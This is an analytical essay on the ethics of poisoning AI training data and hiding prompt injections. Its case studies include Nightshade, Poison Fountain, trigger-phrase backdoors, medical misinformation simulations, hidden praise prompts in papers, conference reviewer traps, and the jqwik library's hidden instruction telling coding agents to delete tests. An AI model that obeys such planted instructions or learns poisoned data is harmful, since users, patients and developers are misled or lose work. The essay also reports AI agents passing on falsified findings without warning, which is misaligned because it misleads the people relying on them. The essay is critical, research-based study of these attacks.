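Obfuscation mostly helps people to avoid something. Vincent and colleagues are interested in how people might use their data to win something. They define data leverage as the power that comes from technologies' dependence on data that people generate. A group exerts it by harming an organisation's technology through its data, by threatening to do so, or by helping a competitor. They describe three "data levers":

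- a data strike, in which people withhold or delete their data;
- data poisoning;
- conscious data contribution, in which people give their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer.

A strike is the easiest of these to justify, because people only withhold their data. Strikers can also use the law to get data deleted. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models trained on them. Small strikes achieve little, though, because losing a few users barely affects a company with billions. Contributing data to a competitor is more promising for a small group. Vincent and colleagues cite earlier work in which data from about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of its best possible performance. This doesn't require deceiving anyone, but it may strengthen a company that turns out to be no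 better than the first, and one person's data often reveals something about their friends.

Vincent and colleagues consider poisoning the most legally and ethically troublesome lever, calling it "inherently deceptive" and possibly illegal. It is also the hardest to use, and if a company finds and deletes the poisoned data, the campaign achieves no more than a strike would have. Someone who chooses poisoning therefore needs a reason to think the other two levers would fail. An artist may have one, because her pictures are already in circulation, scrapers ignore her refusals, and her market may have no competitor that pays for licences.

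Treating poison as leverage rather than as a weapon also means that there has to be a demand the other side could meet, because leverage is for bargaining. Vincent and colleagues imagine a group that poisons some of its contributions and offers an "antidote" in return for a concession. Nightshade's makers demand that developers get permission. Poison Fountain's organisers haven't asked for anything that a company could grant and still be an AI company.

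### How a small group can steer a model

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out a mathematical theory of how such groups succeed. In their model, a firm trains an algorithm on data from a whole population. A collective is a fraction α of that population whose members agree to change their own data according to a common plan. The firm therefore learns from a mixture:

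P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

Here P₀ is the data as people would ordinarily supply it, and P* is the data once people follow the plan. The collective's success, S(α), measures how far the trained model does what its members wanted. For example, if freelancers want a platform's software to give a high rating to profiles with a certain feature, success is the probability that it gives such a profile that rating. If members want the software to ignore something, such as a sensitive personal characteristic, success is the probability that its decision stays the same with or without that information. The critical mass for a given level of success is the smallest α at which some plan achieves it.

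Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a language model more than 2,000 times to predict people's skills from nearly 30,000 résumés on a freelancing platform. The results closely matched the theory. When members of a collective could change both their résumés and the skills listed for them, a tiny fraction of the population was enough to control the model's predictions. When they could change only the résumé text, they needed a larger group and could not reliably control the model's first choice. The better the firm trained its model, the smaller the group that could steer it.

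They call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", arguing that members are legitimately pursuing their own interests where these differ from the firm's. That is fair in some cases. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines music fans who coordinate their playlists to influence what a platform recommends to others, and contrasts this authentic behaviour with adversarial methods. A fan who adds a song to a playlist has really added it, and others may listen to it. But freelancers who claim skills they lack are deceiving clients, even if they act together.

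Collectives also have a problem with free riders. Suppose that joining costs each member c, and that people who stay out still get a share γ of the benefit. Hardt and colleagues show that joining is in a person's own interest only if

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

Once the group is successful enough, everyone has a reason to join and the group sustains itself. But if outsiders get nearly the whole benefit, γ is close to 1 and the condition is almost impossible to meet. Nightshade is in roughly this position. If poisoning leads developers to license pictures, artists who never poisoned anything can sell licences too, so each artist has a selfish reason to leave the work to others. Those who do take part are then likely to be the most committed, and their views may not be typical.

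Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, note that real movements tend to be split into groups that differ in size and goals. In experiments for *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that almost always succeeded alone could succeed only about a quarter of the time when a second group was also acting. A group can therefore thwart other people the system acts on, as well as the firm, without knowing those people exist.

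### Power without a mandate

An ordinary strike needs many participants, because the employer carries on if only a few members of a large workforce walk out. Organisers therefore have to persuade their colleagues. This is a burden, but it also acts as a check, because a strike that most workers think foolish will usually collapse. Data poisoning removes this check when a small group can change a model that millions use without persuading anyone else.

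The few people who can poison data effectively may already be powerful. Vincent and colleagues write that machine learning researchers and others with strong technical skills are best placed to do it, and that these people are already relatively privileged. They add that hate groups have influenced search engines by filling gaps in online content with hateful material, and might use other kinds of data leverage in the same way. Companies can do it too, and if small numbers are enough for illustrators, they are also enough for advertisers. A Monash media researcher told AdNews that what poison groups do is functionally similar to what brands do when they try to influence AI answers.

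Defenders of poisoning can reply that AI companies have no mandate either, since a small number of executives decided on mass scraping without a vote. This is a good reply to the companies, who can hardly complain when others impose decisions the same way. But it doesn't work as a reply to users, because neither side gave them a say.

They can also reply that protest has never needed a majority, and that minorities need it most when the majority is against them. That is right, but protest by a few people normally works by changing other people's minds, and the majority still decides what to do. Poisoning makes a model worse whether or not anyone agrees with the poisoner. An emergency may sometimes justify acting without agreement. If someone opens a floodgate because a dam is about to burst, for example, we expect them to have good evidence that the dam is failing and that opening the floodgate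 will help. Poison Fountain's organisers share their fear with serious scientists, but they have not shown that their remedy would make anyone safer. And if machine intelligence threatens everybody, we all have a claim to a say in how to respond.

An artist has a much better claim to decide what happens to her own pictures. Poisoning is most defensible when it stays close to that claim: she alters only her own work, states publicly that it is not available for training, and wants something a developer could give her. An individual artist can use Nightshade this way. Whether that makes the poisoning legitimate depends on how it affects everyone else, which she can't control and may never find out. A union can call off a strike, but the poisoned copies already in public datasets would remain even if developers agreed to license every picture tomorrow.

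## Who else is harmed when training data is poisoned?

A poisoned page harms a bystander only if it gets into a collection of web pages, then into the training data that a developer selects from that collection, then into what a model learns, and finally into an answer that somebody trusts. Researchers have seen false or worthless material get through each of these steps, but nobody has traced a protester's page through all of them to a user.

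### From a web page to a training set

Many developers start with pages that Common Crawl has already collected. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) describes Common Crawl as a small non-profit whose free archive goes back to 2008. Many researchers use the archive, and since 2020 it has been one of the most important sources of AI training data.

Zhang and colleagues searched the archive for the output of tools that Reddit users had disclosed. In the crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 different documents: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain, the service that supplies faulty code and text to damage models. The total excludes another 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post had disclosed them. Poison and tarpit pages therefore reach the archive, but the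 tools' developers ran all of these sites, and the archive had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site the researchers checked.

Before training a model, developers filter out material that looks like junk. To see whether filters would stop Poison Fountain's output, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service. Of the 164 pieces of code they checked by hand, 109 (66.5%) had at least one defect, such as broken logic or a command that does not exist. They then ran all the collected code through the public filtering pipeline used for StarCoder2, an open model that writes code. The pipeline passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of real code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the hand-checked pieces that passed, 65.2% were defective, so filtering barely changed the defect rate. Real code contains bugs too, and the researchers did not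 check any of it by hand, so it is unclear how much worse Poison Fountain's code is.

The pipelines were more likely to catch text. They let through between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, depending on the pipeline, and at most 6.7% of the pages the researchers generated with Nepenthes and Iocaine.

These are tests of what would happen, and the code test assumes that somebody has uploaded the faulty code to a public repository, since StarCoder2 learned from those and not from web pages. The pipelines are also all public, while commercial developers use their own, which may be better or worse.

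The only tarpit output seen directly in a finished training set is one page in FineWeb, a large public dataset made from Common Crawl's archive. Zhang and colleagues found it by searching the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two crawls. The page came from Nepenthes and was a string of nonsense that ran together the Red Sox, the Dutch and Las Vegas. The archive held 36 Nepenthes pages from those two crawls, so nearly all of them did not end up in FineWeb. FineWeb covered the web only up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. One page of nonsense among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to hurt anyone, but it shows that tarpit output can get into a training set.

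### From a training set to a model

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect on models has to be inferred. The best-known evidence that a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to affect a model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They poisoned the training data so that a hidden trigger phrase would make a model produce gibberish. Doing this reliably took 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that a poisoner needs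 to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The models in the study behaved normally without the trigger, so the study does not show that 250 bad pages can ruin a chatbot. The researchers intended this, since a hidden trigger is of little use to an attacker if the model is obviously broken. Making a model worse at everything is a different goal, and the study does not show how much poison that would take. Nightshade did cause general damage in its makers' own tests, but those tests were on models that generate images.

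Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Nolan (2025) wrote in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* that the study had affected "the largest models on the market", but the study's largest model had 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are much larger.

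The result should worry bystanders more than it encourages protesters. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, told Nolan that somebody could make a model less helpful to particular groups, for example by having it react to the language they speak. He added that a model that works slightly worse is harder to spot than one that has stopped responding. A hidden trigger would therefore be more useful to someone targeting a minority than to an illustrator seeking payment.

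The case that comes closest to showing bad text pass all the way from a page, through a model, to a reader was an accident. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) examines the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". It first arose when two papers from the 1950s were scanned and the software joined words from neighbouring columns. It later appeared in two Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 snippets of the original papers, it consistently completed them with the term, while earlier models did not. Later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, still produced it.

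By April 2025, the term was in 22 papers. Snoswell and colleagues think models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, and that AI helped spread it. Both are inferences, since OpenAI does not publish its training data in detail and some of the papers are older than the models. But the case is good evidence that an error can persist in successive models without anyone deliberately putting it there.

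### When patients bear the harm

A false statement about a drug could kill someone, whereas a silly phrase in a microscopy paper does little damage. Eric Oermann's team published a simulation of medical data poisoning in Nature Medicine in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre, the team added medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular training dataset, and examined models trained on the result. One false claim they explored was that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthetic. The risk of medical harm was significantly greater when misinformation made up just 0.001% of the training data.

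TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers at this level contained incorrect information, though it gives no error rate for an unpoisoned model. It also reports that poisoned models gave more harmful answers about medical subjects the researchers had not targeted. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores could easily choose a poisoned one. Further training did not repair the damage. The team's remedy, which compares a model's answers with a database of established medical facts, caught 91.9% of the harmful material.

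The medical study was a simulation, so no patients were harmed. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, says only that such models "could compromise patient safety". Neither Nightshade nor Poison Fountain is meant to spread false medical advice. But Poison Fountain supplies text as well as code, and 41.8% of the 158 text documents that Zhang and colleagues checked stated a made-up fact. The medical study also suggests that the damage can spread beyond the subject that poisoners choose.

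There is firmer evidence that people would encounter such errors. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and in early 2024 put out two blog posts and two papers about it. At least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by that April Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some scientists also cited the papers.

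The chatbots probably found the hoax by searching the web, because they repeated it so quickly. DuckDuckGo's AI summary apparently found the rumour about rabies the same way. We can therefore learn little about training from this case, but it shows how a planted falsehood can end up as personal advice. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that millions of people ask chatbots for medical advice every day, sometimes instead of seeing a doctor.

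### Who pays for the damage?

A large AI company can probably cope with poisoned data better than anyone else who uses the same data. It can run its own crawler, buy licensed material and pay people to look for problems. A university team building a model for a language with few speakers may have to rely on Common Crawl or FineWeb and on public filters. Those filters let Poison Fountain's code through, so the results apply more to the university team than to OpenAI. Snoswell and colleagues note that most researchers outside large technology companies cannot get the computing power to work with Common Crawl at full scale.

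Small developers may suffer even if a campaign succeeds. Suppose Nightshade makes scraped pictures so unreliable that developers have to buy licences. A large company can afford them, but a charity that wants to describe pictures to blind people may not be able to. Poison aimed at the biggest companies could then leave them with fewer competitors.

A charity that trains on an artist's pictures without permission is not entirely a bystander. Its good purpose does not entitle it to her work, and it bears at least some responsibility for using it. But the blind people who depend on the charity's model took nothing from her, and neither did a team that never uses pictures and downloads a text dataset containing somebody's faulty code.

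Poisoned data can also mislead scientists who aren't training a model. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, asked AI agents to research questions such as whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The researchers made altered versions of real datasets that the agents could find, but kept these versions off the public internet. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent reported the false finding without any warning. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs, and sometimes cast doubt on the genuine data instead. A scientist who published a report containing the false finding would be spreading a falsehood in good faith, and could mislead anyone who relied on it, such as an official writing rules for driverless cars.

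Poisoning wastes archives' work as well as polluting their collections. Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site of similar design. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests, but on the Iocaine site it still had 5,053 addresses waiting when they stopped it after 1,500 requests. A small non-profit that wants to record as much of the web as it can is less able to absorb this wasted work than a company with billions to spend.

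Some artists would deny that Common Crawl is a bystander, because it supplies data to the companies they are fighting. That objection is fair, though less so if its crawler obeyed every site's request not to be crawled. It doesn't apply to a historian who uses the archive to see what a website looked like in 2012.

### Harm intended and harm foreseen

Poisoners rarely want to hurt patients, historians or people who are blind, and many philosophers think this matters morally. According to the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, you may sometimes do something that you know will harm an innocent person. The harm must be neither your goal nor your means of achieving it, and the good you do must be important enough to justify the harm. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that some people living nearby will die, may meet these conditions,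 but one who bombs their homes to frighten the enemy into surrendering does not.

A rough test for telling the two pilots apart is whether each one's plan would still work if no bystander got hurt. If the homes turned out to be empty, the first pilot would be relieved, but the second pilot's plan would have failed.

Nightshade can pass this test. Suppose a developer tests a new image model before release, finds that it draws cows instead of cars, scraps it and buys licensed pictures. The artists get what they wanted, and no customer receives a bad picture. But if the developer releases the model anyway and gives in only when customers complain, the pressure works partly through the bad pictures those customers receive. An artist who hopes for the first outcome may still get the second, although a bad picture is usually a small harm.

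Poison Fountain is harder to justify under the test. Its organisers want to damage models, and a damaged language model is largely one that gives its users wrong answers. It is hard to intend the damage without intending the wrong answers, so the organisers can't easily say that they merely foresee the harm to users. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Similarly, a bomber who kills people in their houses cannot escape blame by saying that he intended them only to seem dead until the war was over.

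Critics of the doctrine of double effect, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, think that people's intentions bear on their character but not on whether their acts are permissible. If they are right, poisoners can't defend the poisoning by saying they meant no harm to users, and have to justify it by what it is likely to achieve. Even defenders of the doctrine require the harm to be proportionate to the good, which is a demanding standard when the victims are not liable to any harm. Getting artists paid might justify making pictures slightly worse, but it would not justify a risk of dangerous medical advice.

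Michael Walzer, writing about war, added that soldiers must not only avoid intending harm to civilians but also try to reduce it, even if that puts them in more danger. An artist who alters only her own pictures already limits harm in a similar way. Someone planting false text can at least avoid subjects such as medicine, where one believable error may do more harm than a thousand strange pictures.

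A website owner who uses Poison Fountain can't take even that precaution, because the service's anonymous operator decides what the pages contain. Zhang and colleagues counted 11 new versions between February and June 2026, each of which took effect without the website owners doing anything. An owner who joined to feed broken code to a crawler has no control over what the same pages will contain next month.

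### Should developers have checked?

Defenders of poisoning can reply that developers are responsible for checking the data they take. A company that copies billions of pages without permission and sells the result as reliable has little reason to complain that some of the pages were wrong. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* found that AI builders had often used Common Crawl's data uncritically. The web was also full of mistakes before anyone poisoned it, so a careful developer would need to check its data even without poisoning.

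Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the poisoner has to act first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Artists who cloak their pictures are at the same disadvantage as poisoners. Mavroudis told Nolan that companies should treat data as manufacturers treat their supply chains, verifying where it comes from and testing the product more thoroughly. When Gyevnár and colleagues had the agents check where each dataset came from and whether it agreed with related ones, no run ended in an unnoticed false conclusion.

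Checking a whole training set is harder than checking a few datasets. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to look for the defects that people had found in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human verdict ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.92. Removing known errors can also remove useful text. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter that deleted every mention of "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense.

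Even if a developer was negligent in not checking its training data, that does not excuse the person who poisoned it. Suppose a restaurant keeps stealing mushrooms from a man's garden, and he plants poisonous ones among them. The restaurant should not have stolen the mushrooms and should certainly have inspected them before cooking them, so it has little right to complain. The diners can complain about the restaurant, and also about the gardener, because he knew the mushrooms would be served. A warning on his gate would strengthen his case against the restaurant, but it would not answer the diners' complaint, because they would never see it.

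The gardener would have a better excuse if he expected the restaurant to notice the mushrooms and throw them away. Some artists who use Nightshade are in that position, since they would be content for a developer's filter to discard their pictures. Poison Fountain's organisers hope that developers' filters will fail, so they cannot also rely on those filters to protect the public.

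## When may someone hide an instruction for an AI to find?

Someone who hides an instruction for an AI, known as a prompt injection, can usually foresee whose work or decision it will affect, because it acts only on an AI that reads the text containing it. People who poison training data cannot know whom they will affect, since the data may pass into many models. Scientists, conference organisers, programmers and a person suing a medical company have all used prompt injections. Several of them justified this by saying they wanted to find out whether an AI was doing a job that people were supposed to do themselves.

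### Requests for praise in scientific papers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had hidden instructions to AI in their preprints, which are papers posted online, often before review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, identified 18 such preprints. Authors requested a positive review in ten, a recommendation to accept the paper in three, and both in two. In the other three, they listed strengths for the AI to praise and minor faults for it to mention. The true number may be higher, because Lin could not search the copies that authors sent to conferences.

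Such requests can raise review scores. Lin cites research in which injected text raised them from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, the hidden requests made no difference when the user had asked the AI for criticism.

One author planned to withdraw a paper after the news came out. Another defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. This defence has some basis, because many journals forbid reviewers to use AI and the rule is hard to enforce. Teachers set prompt traps for students for much the same reason.

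Lin replies that a genuine trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author, for instance by making the AI review some other paper. In all 18 preprints, the authors instead asked for something they wanted. The reply is convincing, especially because an author who wanted to expose a lazy reviewer would have had to read a glowing review, suspect that a machine wrote it, and complain to the editors. An author who kept quiet would have had a better chance of publication, and nobody would have caught the reviewer.

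Lin became more cautious about the authors' motives over time. In the first version, from July 2025, Lin called the practice research misconduct and took the self-serving requests as a sign of intent to manipulate. In the version published in 2026, Lin called it a "questionable research practice", a lesser charge. Many of the requests were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought. That is a fair reason to judge some of the authors less harshly, but it doesn't support the claim that they were testing reviewers, because a copied request for praise is still a request for praise.

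The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reached a similar view within days of the news. In a statement in its *Publication Ethics*, ICML called it scientific misconduct to submit a paper with a hidden prompt intended to get a favourable review from an AI. ICML had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to produce reviews with AI, but it did not accept this as an excuse, just as an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to take bribes. It added that hidden prompts intended to detect reviewers' use of AI are acceptable.

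The comparison with bribery is right about the excuse, but a bribed reviewer knows about the bribe, while a reviewer who gives a paper to a chatbot doesn't know that the author has tampered with the answer. That reviewer may not be breaking a rule, either. Lin reports that 46% of the top 100 medical journals prohibit AI in peer review, 32% allow it within limits, and 22% give no guidance. An author who hides a request for praise will therefore sometimes deceive a reviewer who has done nothing wrong.

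If a reviewer has broken the rules and is passing off a machine's judgement as their own, Korsgaard's argument about people who deceive first might leave that reviewer with little right to complain about a hidden request. But authors compete for places at a conference, and an honest author whose paper loses out to one with a hidden request has deceived nobody, so the argument doesn't weaken that author's complaint.

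ICML found a handful of these requests in papers it had already accepted. It let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably arranged their travel, but it reported the authors to its board. It was much stricter with reviewers the following year.

### When the organisers set the trap

ICML offered two rules on AI use in reviewing for its 2026 conference. The stricter rule banned AI, while the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on the stricter rule for their own papers. ICML announced in advance that reviewers who broke their assigned rule might have their own submissions rejected.

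Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, who ran the conference, explain that they assigned the stricter rule only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either. This is much closer to real consent than most of what passes for agreement between people and AI companies. The reviewers knew what they were promising and had an alternative. (An author who wanted no AI used on their own paper did have to accept the same rule as a reviewer, but that seems only fair.)

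The organisers then placed a prompt trap in every submitted paper. An AI that followed it would leave a mark in its review, and the mark differed from paper to paper. The organisers had less than a one in ten billion chance of picking any given mark, so a human reviewer would hardly ever produce the right one by accident. Someone also checked every flagged review by hand, to avoid punishing people who had merely noticed the trap and mentioned it.

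Agarwal and colleagues flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who were not supposed to use AI. They rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the designated reviewer for each had broken the rule. They also removed 51 people from reviewing because more than half of each person's reviews were flagged. They estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at one in ten thousand.

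The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total. But the total includes reviews by people who were allowed some AI, so the rate among those who had promised to use none must have been higher. The organisers also say that the trap was easy to get round and may have caught only the most careless reviewers. The organisers therefore have good evidence that some reviewers broke their word, but they know only the minimum number who did.

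The figure of 0.0001 means that coincidence is a very unlikely explanation for any of the flags, but it doesn't measure how much a reviewer relied on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a flag establishes only that the reviewer used AI at some point, and implies nothing about the quality of the review or the reviewer's intentions. A reviewer who read a paper closely and then asked a chatbot to write up the result might look the same as one who never opened the paper. Both would have broken their promise to use no AI at all, but they don't seem equally to blame.

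The trap did not harm honest reviewers, because it did nothing unless an AI read the paper. The penalty, however, also affected people who had broken no rule. Machine learning papers usually have several authors, and a student whose senior colleague broke the reviewing rule lost a place at the conference along with him. Other authors lost reviews that the organisers had to delete, and the people managing those papers had to find new reviewers at short notice. Officials also punish innocent teammates when they disqualify a relay team because one runner took drugs, but that team would otherwise keep a medal it won by cheating. Nobody showed that the rejected papers had gained anything from the bad reviews, which were of other people's work. Rejecting them serves as a deterrent, but it partly punishes bystanders. The penalty is easier to defend because ICML had announced it and a rejected paper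 can go to another conference.

### The objections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, put similar traps in the papers it sent out in 2026. Its reviewers may use chatbots for background research but may not upload the papers, because that would breach confidentiality. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports several objections.

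Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found the hidden text in the first of eight papers he had to review. He rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put the text there. He changed his mind only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw researchers discussing it on Reddit. He suspects that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason and never learned of their mistake. NeurIPS says it has been telling reviewers who ask about the prompts not to penalise the papers.

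Auer's mistake was easy to make. Since 2025, reviewers have had good reason to treat hidden text in a paper as a sign of cheating, so a conscientious reviewer who finds some will probably blame the authors. Answering reviewers' questions does not help an author whose reviewer feels too certain to ask. These authors are bystanders. They neither used AI nor set the trap, and they can't see what the organisers added to their work unless they happen to be sent a copy. Sara Atito, of the University of Surrey, found the text in the conference's version of her own paper and in all four papers she reviewed.

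NeurIPS told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the prompts in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention". That may be a good reason to keep the details secret, but reviewers could avoid Auer's mistake if they were told only that the organisers may have added hidden text, and were asked to report it instead of judging the authors by it. ICML's experience suggests that such a notice would not ruin the trap, since 795 reviews set off ICML's own trap even though it was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period. A completely secret trap might have caught more people, but catching them would have to be worth the risk to innocent authors.

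Auer also objects to the whole idea, writing that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He has a point, since reviewers mostly work without pay and may resent a secret test. But authors depend on the relationship too, and a reviewer who promises to read a paper and then hands it to a chatbot has already damaged that relationship. We don't usually think that a ticket inspector insults honest passengers. But inspectors work openly, in uniform, which is another reason for conferences to announce their traps.

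Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, told The Transmitter that he had "hardly seen such strong support for anything" in his years of working on peer review. He helped develop the method, so he is not a neutral judge of its popularity. But Agarwal and colleagues thank reviewers who wrote in to admit what they had done, and those reviewers had good reason to dispute the result if they thought it unfair.

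Atito complains that traps put too much blame on reviewers and don't address the larger problems of peer review. Lin would partly agree. He describes reviewers exhausted by a surge of submissions, thinks a total ban on AI is probably impractical, and favours bringing AI into the process openly. Starting with its 2026 conference, for example, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every paper a clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. Lin also suggests that journals set harmless traps of their own. A conference is more justified in catching reviewers who use AI in a forbidden way if it also gives tired reviewers a permitted way to use it, as ICML did.

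### Marking careless contributions to software

Volunteers who maintain free software have much the same problem as the conferences. Strangers send them changes to the code, and many now come from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit programs with little supervision. A contributor may spend two minutes on such a change and never read it, but the maintainers have to check it and look after it for years.

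*Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes how two large Linux projects responded. Both have a public file that tells coding agents how to behave in the project. NetworkManager, which handles network connections, added an instruction for agents to mark any message they write to the maintainers, and its automatic checks look for the mark. systemd, which starts and supervises other programs, has agents add a reminder that a person must delete by hand before submitting the change. If the submission still contains the reminder, the person probably did not look at the change.

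These traps are barely hidden, since anyone can open the file. The maintainers are also entitled to decide how people contribute to their project. Even the word "injection" is doubtful here, because an agent working on a project is supposed to follow the project's instructions. According to Churchill, neither project wants to ban AI. An older version of the systemd file, available on Debian Sources as *AGENTS.md*, already had a section on disclosing AI contributions, so the project had told contributors about the policy before it added the trap.

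NetworkManager's mark shows that an agent wrote a message, but the person behind it may have studied every line of code and only wanted help with their English. systemd's reminder comes closer to showing whether anyone checked the work, which is what the maintainers care about. It can still mislead them if a careful contributor forgets to delete it, but that person can fix the mistake and submit the change again. NetworkManager should presumably treat its mark as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of carelessness.

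### jqwik and the instruction to delete

jqwik is a free library that programmers use to test software written in the language Java. On 25 May 2026, its maintainer, Johannes Link, released version 1.10.0. Whenever someone ran their tests with it, the new version also printed an instruction telling AI coding agents to delete all the jqwik tests and code. Link had hidden the instruction from people watching the tests run. A Java developer named Ramon Batllet found it two days later, after an automatic update had installed the new version.

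Link had serious reasons and had made them public. According to *protestware for coding agents* (2026), he had argued on his blog the previous November that generative AI is unethical and that a software project is entitled to oppose it. TechSpot lists his concerns as energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and the unresolved treatment of intellectual property, which he thinks outweigh the benefits. In the discussion that followed Batllet's discovery, Link called the instruction "openly communicated resistance". He had given the relevant code a name that made its purpose obvious, his release notes strongly discouraged using the library with coding agents, and his user guide eventually included an explanation. In the guide, he describes hiding the message as a courtesy to human readers, who would otherwise find it in the way. He later compared the instruction to telling someone to eff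 themselves, which suggests that he meant it more as an insult than as a plan to destroy anyone's work. After receiving threats, he declined to say more until he had seen a lawyer.

Some of this is persuasive. Link gives his library away, owes nobody a version that suits AI agents, and may say what he thinks of them. "Openly communicated" is harder to accept. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), from a company that sells software security tools, reports that the original release notes did not mention the hidden instruction and that Link added it after the complaints. A general warning about agents may have been there from the start, but users could not have learned from it that the library would try to get their files deleted. The source code was public, but, as *protestware for coding agents* observes, few projects spend time reviewing a minor update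 to a testing tool. Link hid the message from the people whose files were at risk, even though people who studied his code could find it.

Programmers have used their packages to protest before. In 2022, the package node-ipc began overwriting files on computers with Russian and Belarusian internet addresses, while other packages only displayed messages against the war in Ukraine. *Protestware for coding agents* places jqwik closest to the packages that displayed messages, because the library deletes nothing itself. It only prints text, which has an effect only if a reader treats it as a command.

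That comparison makes jqwik's message look milder than it was. The anti-war messages were for people, who could agree or dismiss them, whereas Link wrote his for programs that can delete files. Telling a neighbour to knock down his own wall is rude, but telling his builders to do it while he is out is worse, even if most builders would phone him first.

No one has reported losing any work. Snyk describes one case in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, noticed the instruction, refused to follow it and traced it to the library. If Link expected every agent to do this, he has a better excuse, just as the man with the poisonous mushrooms would if he expected the restaurant to throw them away. But Link couldn't have known how every agent would behave, and if he meant the message only as an insult, it would have worked just as well without mentioning deletion.

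Batllet made the central objection, though he said he had no problem with Link's defensive intent. He wrote that an agent has no interests of its own, so the harm falls on "the human operator downstream". Some of those operators had chosen to use AI on their code, which Link thinks is wrong, but many had chosen jqwik long before he raised any objection. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, pointed out that the instruction covered tests users had written themselves.

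A maintainer can withdraw support, argue with his users or stop publishing new versions, whatever the licence says about their rights, but he has no authority over code that other people wrote and keep on their own computers. Two commenters on the technology site OSNews missed this main point when they argued about whether Link had the authority to act as he did. One mocked the complaints, saying that people who stopped using jqwik were doing the only thing Link had asked of them. The other replied that Link had released jqwik under an open-source licence and so had no right to approve or forbid particular uses.

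Link's next version, 1.10.1, is the best evidence that he didn't need the threat of deletion. According to Snyk, it tells agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results, and it hides the message only if the user turns that option on. An agent that ignores a failed test could still cause trouble, but this version makes the same protest without putting anyone's files at risk.

### A hidden message to the court

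Matthew Elliott was representing himself in a Connecticut court, where he was suing a medical company, New York Bariatric Group. In July 2026, he filed a motion with hidden text asking any AI that read it to agree with the motion and help reverse a court clerk's earlier decision. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone working for the court noticed something odd about the layout. The court doesn't use AI to review its documents.

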